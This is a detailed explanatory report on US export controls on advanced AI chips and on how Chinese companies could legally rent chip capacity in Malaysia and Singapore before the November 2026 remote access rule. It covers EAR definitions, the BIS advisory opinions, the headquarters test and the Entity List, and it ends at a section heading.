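# Chinese companies' legal access to American AI cloud services in Singapore and Malaysia, and what US export controls miss

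## Chips, cloud services and the licences that govern them

A Chinese technology company needs a US government licence before its Singapore subsidiary can buy an advanced AI chip from Nvidia, the American company that designs most of them. For years, the subsidiary could rent the same chip without a licence in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, and run its software on it from Shanghai. This was possible because US export controls regulate the movement of goods, and renting a chip does not involve moving it.

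Export controls require a seller to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the US controls on commercial goods that also have military uses. In October 2022 it added advanced AI chips to its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS said it did so because AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Chinese companies could still rent the use of advanced chips. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, cites INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and describes such arrangements as entirely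 legal under US law as of May 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide a large volume of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This remote access rule also requires a licence for shipments of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or has an American parent.

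### Who owns the chip

Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, fabricates the silicon. Nvidia (2022) says the H100, its leading data-centre chip of that generation, is made with a TSMC process adapted for Nvidia. TSMC or a specialist packaging firm joins the silicon to its memory, and Nvidia sells the finished chip to a server vendor such as Dell or Supermicro. The vendor mounts several chips, often eight, in one machine with ordinary processors and network cards, and owns the chips until it sells the machine.

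The buyer is usually a cloud operator, a company that sells time on computers. The operator then owns the chips, although a bank or leasing company sometimes holds legal title to the servers. Amazon and Microsoft build many of their own data centres. Smaller operators often lease a hall from a data-centre owner, who owns the land, building, power supply and cooling plant but not the chips. The cloud customer pays for hours of use and owns only the data and software it loads.

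A chip may therefore change owner two or three times between Nvidia and the cloud operator, and BIS can require a licence for each transfer. The operator then keeps title and possession of the chip while customers use it, though a long contract can make this arrangement resemble a sale. Tan writes that much of the new computing power in Southeast Asia will serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years, a large part of an AI chip's useful life.

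### Colocation, GPU rental and hosted models

"Cloud" is a loose word for several products, and they give the customer very different degrees of control.

Colocation is the closest a customer can get to having its own computer room. The provider leases out space, power and cooling, and the customer brings its own servers. The customer owns the chips, chooses all the software, decides who else may log in, and can take the machines away. But a supplier must first deliver the chips to the customer, so a Chinese-owned company that uses colocation still needs a licence to buy them.

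In GPU rental, which lawyers call infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the operator owns the servers and the customer uses them over a network. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips that do most AI work. The customer installs its own programs, loads its own data, and can train a model from scratch and copy the result home. The operator decides where the hardware is located and can cut the customer off. It could also monitor what the customer runs, but according to Tan, cloud providers generally say they do not, partly to protect customers' privacy. For developing AI, renting GPUs is close to a full substitute for owning them. Tan judges rented computing power more than sufficient for training the most advanced models and for intelligence analysis. The exceptions are uses such as autonomous weapons, which need the chip to be physically present.

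A hosted model is a finished AI model that stays on its provider's servers. Customers send it requests, usually through a programming interface (API), and control only those requests and a handful of settings. They do not choose the chips. They also do not receive the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, so they cannot copy the model or run it elsewhere. Every request passes through the provider's machines, and the provider can log or refuse it.

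US law treats renting GPUs and buying access to an American hosted model separately, even when one company sells both from the same building. A Chinese company that rents GPUs gets computing capacity, which it can use to build its own model. If it buys access to a hosted model, it gets the output of a model that someone else has already paid to train.

### When a transaction needs a licence

BIS looks at what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. It considers the item and destination together, but the user or the use can trigger a licence requirement even where the destination alone would not.

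BIS maintains a list of controlled products, each with a code. AI chips above a set performance, such as the H100, carry the code 3A090. Computers that contain such chips carry the code 4A090, so putting a chip in a server does not exempt it from control. The code determines which destinations require a licence. BIS sorts countries into groups, and Country Group D:5 holds those under a US arms embargo, including China. The 2023 rule required a licence for exports to D:5 and two other groups of countries of concern, except countries that BIS also placed in certain groups of closer partners. The requirement did not cover Singapore or Malaysia, so a Malaysian-owned operator in Johor could buy thousands of H100s without applying to BIS. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have ended that by extending licensing worldwide, but BIS never enforced it.

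Whether an export needs a licence can depend on who receives it. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to whom exports of specified items need a licence, wherever those parties are. The headquarters test similarly applies a licence requirement to a whole class of companies, based on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, which is why the Singapore subsidiary needs a licence to buy.

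Controls on use depend on what the exporter knows. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. BIS publishes red flags that should prompt an exporter to ask more questions, and the 2023 rule added five. Supercomputers in China were an early target of these controls. The remote access rule is similar because it depends on what a supplier knows about a data centre's future customers.

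The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announces in advance how it will review each class of licence application: with a presumption of approval, case by case, or with a presumption of denial, which in practice discourages most people from applying. It can change this policy without changing the licence requirement itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, and of comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026. To qualify, an applicant must list any remote users who are in China or seven other places, or who have a parent there, and must explain how the receiving facility will limit IaaS to keep out unauthorised users. A licence can therefore carry terms about renting, but the operator in Johor needed no licence, so BIS could not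 impose terms that way.

All of these controls apply only to transactions in goods, software or technology. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University explained in 2023 that BIS regarded cloud computing as a service, and that its controls on items, uses and users did not cover services.

### Chips made and resold outside the United States

An H100 can be made in Taiwan, installed in a server elsewhere in Asia and shipped to Johor without entering the United States. American rules still apply to it, mainly through the foreign direct product rule. Under that rule, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if its maker produced it directly from specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is the product of such technology. The rule covers practically every advanced AI chip, including those that no American company designed,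 because leading chip factories depend on American machines and chip designers depend on American software.

The AI chip version of the rule at first covered only certain destinations. BIS added more in 2023, and the AI Diffusion Rule extended the coverage worldwide. BIS has now formally withdrawn most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide coverage. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers this a major development in its client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

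Under a separate test, a foreign product that contains American parts is normally subject to the EAR only if controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value, 25% for most destinations. Content below that share is *de minimis*, too small to count. Morrison Foerster point out that the remote access rule has no such threshold when the seller knows that the chips will end up in a use the rule restricts.

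US jurisdiction also continues after a chip is resold. If a distributor in Singapore sends an H100 server to Johor, the shipment is a reexport, meaning it goes from one foreign country to another. If the operator in Johor then sells the server to another company in Malaysia, or changes what it is used for, that is an in-country transfer. Either step can need a US licence, even though the parties are foreign and the server is outside the US. Moving a chip to a user, place or use that the rules forbid is an offence called diversion. Rental is different, though news coverage often conflates the two. A smuggler breaks the rules about where a chip may go, but the operator who rented out chips in Johor left them where the seller had lawfully shipped them.

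### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

To decide which chips are advanced enough to control, BIS uses a number called total processing performance (TPP). The 2023 rule defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the computation in AI models consists mostly of such steps. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. In practice, 2 × MacTOPS is the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOPS or TOPS), and TPP is that speed times the number of bits in each input.

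The performance measure used in the export controls multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, because chips can run faster at lower precision. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so both formats give the same result. When formats give different results, the highest one counts.

There is one trap in the datasheet. Nvidia's headline speeds assume "sparsity", a technique that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles the nominal rate. BIS counts only dense calculations, without the skipping, so most of the printed figures need halving. For the SXM version of the H100, the one that goes into large AI servers, the datasheet from Nvidia gives these results:

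| Number format | Datasheet speed (trillion operations per second) | Dense speed | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 (tensor core) | 67 | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |
| FP16 (tensor core) | 1,979 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| FP8 (tensor core) | 3,958 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |

The H100's TPP is 15,832. Forgetting to halve the FP8 figure gives 31,664, which would put the chip in the wrong class under the January 2026 policy.

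The main threshold in the 2023 rule is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. Its predecessor, the A100, only just exceeds the threshold: Nvidia rates it at 312 TFLOPS at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 4,992. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls in the top control class if it has at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre of silicon. The H100, at 814 square millimetres, has about 19. A lower class covers somewhat weaker data-centre chips.

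TPP is a crude measure because it captures a chip's theoretical peak performance but not how fast data reaches the chip from memory, which often limits real AI work. BIS partly accounted for this in January 2026, when it introduced case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H100 is under both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes per second.

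The relevant figure for a whole data centre is aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all its chips. A server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of 126,656, and a thousand H100s have about 15.8 million. The remote access rule sets its threshold in aggregate TPP.

### US chip controls from October 2022 to November 2026

- October 2022: BIS restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and of computers that contain them.
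- November 2023: A simpler performance test takes effect, with more countries on the list and a headquarters test for Chinese-owned buyers elsewhere.
- December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extends the rules on foreign-made goods and adds controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use.
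- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule and, a day later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), on the checks that chip factories and packaging firms must make.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which leaves the status of some older guidance unclear.
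- January 2026: Exports of H200-class chips to China move to case-by-case review.
- May 2026: The Commerce Department says that it will enforce the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.
- November 2026: The remote access rule takes effect, and BIS formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

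## Whether using a chip from abroad counts as an export

When a company in Shanghai runs its software on an H100 in Johor, the chip stays in Malaysia, but data and programs move in both directions, and a finished AI model may be transferred to China. Whether any of this counts as an export depends on a few definitions in the EAR and on three letters that BIS wrote between 2009 and 2014, well before AI developers rented chips by the thousand.

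### What has to move or be disclosed

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, which is part of the EAR, defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, in any manner. Emailing a controlled blueprint abroad counts, as does shipping a crate. Reexports and in-country transfers are the equivalents for items already abroad.

Other definitions deal with disclosure. "Technology" in the EAR means, roughly, the information someone needs to develop, make or use a product. A release is when a foreign person learns controlled technology or sees controlled source code (the human-readable text of a program) by inspecting an item or through a conversation or document. A release to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export, which BIS treats as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent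 residency. The deemed export rule does not cover compiled programs or goods.

| Event | What must happen | In a rental from Johor to Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Export | An item leaves the United States | Only if the server originally shipped from there |
| Reexport | An item goes from one foreign country to another | Delivery of the server to Johor, but not the rental |
| In-country transfer | The end user or end use changes within one foreign country | Arguable |
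| Release | A foreign person learns controlled technology or source code | Only if the provider discloses some |
| Deemed export | A release to a foreign person in the United States | None, since the chip and the customer are both abroad |

Running a program on an Nvidia chip does not reveal the chip's design, so an ordinary rental involves no release. Whether a rental counts as an in-country transfer is harder to decide.

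### The BIS opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

The EAR did not directly address cloud computing, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Cloud Computing* (2013). BIS dealt with it in advisory opinions, which are written answers to companies' questions.

The first answered an October 2008 inquiry from a company that sold computing capacity for storing data or running "pre-determined programs" on a customer's data. The company could not see which application the customer ran. It asked whether this service was subject to the EAR if no controlled software or technology came with it. BIS (2009) said it was not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

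Another answer in the same letter is more relevant to AI chips. At the time, exporters could ship some computers from the United States under a licence exception that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, in person or over a network. BIS said this bar still applied after a cloud provider acquired the computer, even though the cloud service itself was outside the EAR. But it excused providers when many machines shared the work and nobody could tell which one a user had reached. So BIS already accepted in 2009 that it could restrict remote use through the terms of hardware exports. The excuse is hard to apply to a customer who reserves particular servers for years, because the provider knows which machines that customer is using.

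In January 2011 BIS considered whether a cloud provider needs deemed export licences for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data. It reasoned that the provider is not an exporter and so does not make a deemed export, as quoted in comments to BIS from the software industry group BSA (2023). This is the weakest step in the three opinions, because a deemed export depends on whether a foreign person sees the technology, and a system administrator may see it regardless of who exported the data. The lawyer Clif Burns was unimpressed, writing on his blog page *Archive for the 'Deemed Exports' Category* (2011) that BIS had battled cloud computing a second time without a clear victor.

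The third opinion, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), concerned software that foreign customers use on an American server without downloading it. BIS reaffirmed its 2009 position and found no export of software, since the user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. It added that technology might be exported. The reasoning readily applies to a hosted AI model, whose customers never receive the weights.

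Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that such a customer uses the software exactly as if it were on their own hard drive. Critics of chip rental later made much the same complaint about hardware.

Latham & Watkins, in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), describe the three BIS advisory opinions as specific to their facts, focused on providers rather than users, and never intended as a full set of rules. BIS itself warned in 2009 that different facts might bring different obligations. A company renting GPUs today usually installs its own programs, unlike the "pre-determined programs" of 2008, but the reasoning does not seem to depend on who wrote the software. In late 2023 BSA understood that BIS was considering restrictions on remote access and urged it to reaffirm all three opinions. BIS still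 listed them publicly under *Advisory Opinions* in May 2026.

### The argument that renting is not exporting

The opinions support an argument with three premises:

1. The EAR's licence requirements apply when someone ships, transmits, releases or transfers an item, meaning goods, software or technology.
2. Computing power is a service and not an item.
3. In a rental the chip stays where it is, and the customer receives no controlled software or technology.
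4. Therefore the rental does not export anything to the customer.

The first premise accurately describes most of the EAR, but the regulations also restrict some activities of Americans, including services. The premise also doesn't show what BIS could have regulated. BIS notes in the EAR that its legal authority may extend further than the regulations do. CSET thought in 2023 that BIS arguably had the authority to stop Americans from using controlled chips to provide services to anyone in China. But Senator Dave McCormick has said that BIS cannot require a licence for remote access under current law. He is a sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over it.

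BIS offered little argument for the second premise. The company had called its product a service, and BIS wrote that it "does not contest that description" on the information provided. The label fits a customer who pays by the hour better than it fits the multi-year contracts Tan describes, which look more like equipment leases. But the regulations' definitions of export and transfer do not mention contract length, so the operator has the better case on their wording.

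The third premise is the most problematic, because an in-country transfer can occur even if the chip stays where it is. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys servers for local customers and later gives a Chinese company use of the whole data hall. Under the 2009 reasoning, the end user has not changed, because the Chinese company receives no item and the operator still runs the machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now treats some such cases differently. It says that under the remote access rule, the transfer requires a licence if an overseas data centre starts supplying large volumes of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies after its chips have arrived. BIS also makes claims in the rule about the legality of past rentals, but Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable.

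Two older provisions show that BIS knew how to regulate a transfer of control even when the item itself does not move. An American who transfers control of a spacecraft to a foreign person can be making an export even if the spacecraft stays where it is. And since December 2024, a software licence key that lets someone use controlled hardware has carried the same classification as the hardware. The licence key provision does not mention cloud services, though one could try to argue that a cloud login is such a key. In March 2026, Latham & Watkins still described users in countries such as China as generally free to access advanced chips remotely. BIS had no comparable provision for rented chips before November 2026.

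A common objection is that it makes no sense to restrict a chip but not its use. Tan calls this inconsistency the core rationale for controlling cloud access. The objection does not refute the legal conclusion, because a law can be inconsistent and still apply, but it is much stronger as a criticism of the policy. Renting a chip gives a customer less than owning one, but the differences matter little for training AI models, which was a main concern behind the 2022 controls.

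BIS has since largely accepted this view. It describes the remote access rule as a "logical extension" of the existing controls, and refers in its press release (BIS, 2026) to aligning the treatment of remote access with that of physical shipments. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), reads the new rule as narrowing BIS's older position without entirely overturning it.

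### What crosses the border in a rental

Even if the chip's use is a service, the files that pass between the customer and the data centre could be exports or reexports in their own right. This was their position before November 2026:

| What moves | Direction | Position under the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Shanghai to Johor | Usually outside the EAR |
| The customer's own code | Shanghai to Johor | Usually outside, if written in China or published |
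| The provider's software and manuals | Johor to Shanghai | Can need a licence if subject to the EAR |
| Trained model weights | Johor to Shanghai | Control on some closed models from January 2025, never enforced |
| Other results | Johor to Shanghai | Usually outside, unless they contain controlled software or technology |

Most training data is ordinary text, images or code, which is not "technology" under the EAR, and published information is exempt in any case. But an American engineer who saves a controlled design to a cloud server abroad has exported it, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains. BIS relaxed this rule in 2016 for unclassified files under end-to-end encryption, provided nobody intentionally stores them in a Country Group D:5 country. The exception helps with storage more than with training, because a chip normally has to work on decrypted data.

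The provider can also export something without meaning to. National Law Review's *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* warns that some cloud platforms load software into the memory of the user's computer to make the service faster. This transmits software, whether or not the rest of the service counts as an export. Manuals and consulting can be exports of technology if they are not public.

The server's location matters when a customer downloads the results. Everything in the United States is subject to the EAR, so an export takes place if a foreign customer uses a server there to work out a controlled design and then downloads it. In 2009 BIS said the provider was not the exporter, because the customer received the main benefit. But the customer could not be the exporter either, because under the EAR the exporter must be a person in the United States. The export therefore has no exporter unless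 the provider is acting as the customer's agent.

Trained weights are an AI developer's most valuable file. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule, created a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Under an accompanying foreign direct product rule, if a foreign data centre used controlled chips to produce such weights, the weights and any later fine-tuned versions were subject to the EAR anywhere in the world. A sufficiently advanced closed model trained on H100s in Johor would therefore have been under US jurisdiction when its developer copied it to Shanghai.

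BIS never enforced this control and removed the classification for model weights in November 2026. This was the only US control on what a Chinese developer keeps after renting chips.

### What US law still forbade

A service outside the EAR's item controls could still be illegal for an American to provide. Under section 744.6 of the EAR, "US persons" need a licence for certain kinds of support, including services that involve no controlled item. CSET explains that the term covers US citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, American companies, and anyone located in the United States. It does not cover an American company's separately established foreign subsidiary, but it does cover the subsidiary's American employees and managers.

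BIS confirmed in its 2009 opinion that this section applied to cloud computing. The section then required a licence for services that a US person knew would directly assist missile programmes in or by certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons programmes anywhere. In 2021 BIS extended it to cover support for military-intelligence uses and users in China and several other countries. An American cloud company could not, for example, knowingly rent servers to a Chinese military-intelligence agency without a licence.

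The word "knowingly" limits what this achieves. CSET noted in 2023 that cloud providers had no duty to collect the customer information that would give them such knowledge. A provider that does not look at its customers' work will seldom know that it is helping to design a missile. CSET also warned that wider restrictions on US persons might lead foreign cloud companies to take Americans off their China sales teams.

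Treasury sanctions are separate from the EAR. BIS reminded the company in 2009 that it might need a Treasury licence to serve some places or people even where the EAR did not apply. Neither restriction prevented the rental to an ordinary commercial customer in China.

### The same rental in China, Malaysia and the United States

Suppose that in early 2026 a Chinese company wanted to rent H100s for commercial work from an operator in any one of three countries.

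| | Data centre in China | Data centre in Malaysia | Data centre in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the chips to the operator | Licence needed | No licence, unless the operator or its parent had its headquarters in a country such as China | No licence, because there is no export |
| Renting them to the Chinese company | No licence for the service, but the chips' own licence could restrict access | No licence | No licence |
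| Who is a US person | American staff | American staff | The operator itself |

In China, the obstacle was the supply of chips, even for data centres owned by American companies. CSET wrote in 2023 that data centres there had to rely on smuggled chips or ones they had acquired before October 2022. The licensing policy of January 2026 opened another route. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the exporter must confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale, and the importer must screen its own customers. These terms resemble the access conditions that BIS discussed in 2009.

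The Malaysian operator needed no licence, so no such terms applied to it. If neither the operator nor its staff were US persons, section 744.6 did not apply to the rental either.

If Nvidia sells a server to an operator in Virginia, the sale is not an export, because the server does not leave the country. It is not a reexport or an in-country transfer, because both take place abroad. It is not a deemed export either, even if the operator is Chinese-owned, because a deemed export involves technology or source code and a server is hardware. The server is "subject to the EAR", as everything in the United States is, but that only means BIS would have jurisdiction if someone later shipped it overseas. The headquarters test does not cover the sale either, because it applies only to exports, reexports and transfers.

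Tan writes that Chinese companies can lawfully rent computing power inside the United States and probably do, although there is little information about how much. He suspects that they prefer other countries because the US government can more easily collect intelligence at home. The provider does not have to be American. According to CSET, Alibaba Cloud could buy advanced chips for a data centre in Virginia without the licence it would need to install them in Johor.

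## Where a customer is registered and where its parent is based

Alibaba Cloud needs a licence to install H100s in Johor because its parent is headquartered in China. The location of a headquarters is one of four facts that a US export rule can depend on.

| Test | What the licence requirement depends on | Where US rules use it |
|---|---|---|
| Place of delivery | The country where the item physically arrives | Shipments of advanced chips to China |
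| Place of registration | The country under whose law the company exists | Deciding which companies are US persons |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | The country where the buyer, or the company at the top of its chain of owners, has its head office | Sales of advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad |
| Presence on a list | Whether the government has named the party | The Entity List |

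A customer may be registered in one country, have a parent based in another and take delivery in a third. Alibaba's holding company, for example, is registered in the Cayman Islands but runs the group from Hangzhou. If its Singapore subsidiary orders servers for a data centre in Johor, the buyer is registered in Singapore, the servers are delivered to Malaysia and the ultimate parent is headquartered in China. A test based on registration would be nearly useless here, because even the parent is registered in the Cayman Islands. Conversely, an American company's Shanghai office has an American parent but still needs a licence for chips because they are delivered to China.

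### The headquarters test of 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the headquarters test into section 744.23 of the EAR in November 2023. A seller needed a licence if it knew, at the time of the transaction, that an advanced chip or a computer containing one was destined for a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. This applied even where exports otherwise needed no licence, including in close American allies, so a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary needed a licence in Tokyo as well as in Singapore.

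In 2023, BIS said it wanted to stop Chinese companies from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" to continue training AI models. It addressed overseas data centres that Chinese companies own, but not those where they rent computing power.

The test can still apply when a local company places the order. In a note to the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, BIS explained that a Chinese-headquartered company can trigger the test as the purchaser, a consignee that receives the goods, or the end user. If a Malaysian firm buys servers and hands them to a Chinese company, the Chinese company is the end user. If the Malaysian firm rents them out instead, the customer is not an end user under the reasoning of BIS's 2009 opinion.

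Where every buyer needed a licence, the test also affected the chances of getting one. BIS generally presumed approval for buyers outside Macau and Country Group D:5, but presumed denial for those with headquarters or an ultimate parent there. According to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023), an exporter of some weaker chips could notify BIS of a sale to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere, instead of applying for a licence, and get an answer within 25 days, although BIS could still require a licence.

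### The doubt about the test in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 BIS used the AI Diffusion Rule to move part of the headquarters test, the requirement for the most powerful class of chips, from section 744.23 to section 742.6, as part of the new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new compliance requirements. That could leave exporters unsure whether the older test still applied.

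In the meantime, some Chinese AI companies seem to have used subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia to buy advanced chips legally, according to a *South China Morning Post* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole*. One source put the total in the hundreds of thousands, but it is unclear whether the source meant chips or servers, so the figure is not a very useful measure of scale.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the license requirement still applied to sales anywhere outside the United States if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. The requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule did not cover it. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License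 Requirements* (2026) added that the requirement also applied to computers and other products containing the chips.

BIS has the stronger argument, so it is doubtful that the purchases were legal. Its May 2025 announcement was about *new* requirements, and the headquarters test was already 18 months old. The opposite reading would also mean, oddly, that a Singapore subsidiary needed a licence or an exception for a weaker chip but not for the strongest, because the requirement for the weaker class had stayed in section 744.23. And BIS had said it would not enforce the worldwide requirement in section 742.6, but it had not yet repealed it.

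Still, the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) says the guidance closed an ambiguity that the rollback had created. A seller who had relied on the May 2025 announcement could fairly complain about the lack of notice. BIS made some allowance for this. Until further notice, "bona fide operators" of data centres who otherwise followed the EAR did not have to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of their chips because of the guidance.

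BIS did not define a bona fide operator. Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm, thinks the term could cover several kinds of business in the data-centre industry. The firm reads the allowance as a partial exception to General Prohibition 10, the EAR's ban on knowingly dealing in items involved in a violation. It advises operators to reassess their obligations before they take on new customers, expand, or change their services.

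The 2023 test applied only if the seller had "knowledge" of the buyer's headquarters or parent. In its guidance, BIS describes the requirement in section 742.6 without mentioning knowledge. If that condition no longer applies, a seller who makes an honest mistake about who owns the buyer could be in violation, even if the buyer hid its owner.

### What the Entity List does

The Entity List restricts companies by name. When BIS adds a company, it specifies which items need a licence and how it will review applications. For many companies, the licence requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary servers and office software as well as AI chips. It applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers when the listed company is a party to the transaction.

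Those are all transactions in items, so the list did not stop a listed Chinese company from renting an H100 in Johor. Entity listing did restrict remote use in one setting before November 2026. The January 2026 policy on chip sales to China, printed in the Federal Register, requires the company receiving the chips to screen out unauthorised remote users such as "prohibited part 744 parties". Part 744 of the EAR contains the Entity List.

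BIS can also use the list against the provider. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* describes a BIS warning that it might list foreign parties who train AI models for Chinese-headquartered companies if those models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS could list them even if they had not violated any export rule. For a data-centre operator, listing could mean losing access to new American chips. But BIS has to know what a customer is training before it can list the provider on these grounds.

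### What the 1260H list does not do

The 1260H list, named after a section of the US defence authorisation act for 2021, is the Pentagon's list of companies it says are linked to China's military. Its main legal effects are limits on what the Pentagon itself may buy and from whom. It does not create an export licence requirement, so when the Pentagon added Tencent in January 2025, the listing did not change which chips Tencent could buy or rent under the EAR.

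The two lists are separate measures, though news reports sometimes treat them as degrees of the same sanction. A company can be on either list, both or neither. A 1260H listing may still be useful evidence for an exporter, because the EAR has separate controls on military end users. For example, the 2023 exception for weaker chips did not cover sales to them. But the exporter still has to establish that the customer meets the EAR's definition of a military end user, and the Pentagon's list does not determine that.

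### The 50 percent Affiliates Rule

An Entity List entry traditionally covered the company BIS named but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries. BIS changed this in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which automatically applies Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed entities, alone or in combination (Federal Register, 2025). Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) notes that the rule did the same for BIS's Military End-User List.

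If one listed company owns 30% of a Singapore firm and another owns 25%, the restrictions apply to the firm because the combined stake is 55%. The restrictions also pass down a chain of owners. If a listed company owns half of firm A, and firm A owns half of firm B, the rule covers both firms. The listed company's indirect share of B is only 25%, but A is itself restricted, so its whole stake in B counts.

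The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. After trade talks with China, the White House announced on 1 November 2025 that it would suspend the rule, and BIS did so from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. Egan, Fisch and colleagues warned in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) that the rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted. Four days before that deadline, BIS filed its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which suspends the rule until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES connects the extension to the trade truce in *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). As of early December 2026, the rule is still suspended.

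The Affiliates Rule would add little for advanced AI chips, because the headquarters test already covers a Chinese company's subsidiaries, whether or not BIS has listed the parent. The rule would mostly affect other goods and software, along with companies at least half-owned by listed entities but without a Chinese ultimate parent. It would not have stopped GPU rental, because it extends the Entity List to more companies but not to services.

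### One Singapore subsidiary with three possible parents

Suppose a Singapore subsidiary, wholly owned by a Chinese parent but not itself on any list, wants H100s for ordinary commercial work. It could buy them for delivery in Singapore or Malaysia, rent them there from an operator that is neither Chinese nor American, or pay for access to an American company's hosted model instead. The table shows how the EAR treats each option while the Affiliates Rule is suspended.

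| Transaction | Unlisted parent | Parent on the 1260H list | Parent on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys chips, before 19 November 2026 | Licence needed under the headquarters test | Same | Same, and the parent's own listing applies if it is a party to the sale |
| Buys chips, since 19 November 2026 | Licence needed under the headquarters test and because of the destination | Same | Same, and the parent's own listing applies if it is a party to the sale |
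| Rents chips, before | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Rents chips, since | Above 12 million aggregate TPP, a licence for supplying the chips or putting them to this use | Same | Same |
| Buys access to a hosted model, before | No licence | No licence | No licence, if the provider sends only the model's answers |
| Buys access to a hosted model, since | No licence for the access itself, but very heavy use of a model hosted abroad is unclear | Same | Same, if the provider sends only the model's answers |

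The subsidiary's use of the chips matters much more than which list its parent is on. The 1260H column is identical to the unlisted one.

The remote access rule sets the rental threshold at an aggregate TPP of 12 million, which equals about 758 H100s. The chip supplier or the data centre applies for this licence, not the subsidiary. Below the threshold, the rental itself still needs no licence.

The last row is uncertain because the remote access rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power. The phrase more naturally means access to computing capacity than to a finished model's answers. But someone who sends requests to a hosted model is, in a sense, using the provider's chips, so there is some room to argue that the rule covers a customer whose requests keep hundreds of chips busy in an overseas data centre.

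The Entity List column includes a condition because non-public software or manuals that the provider sends with the access can still be exports.

### Hard cases for the headquarters test

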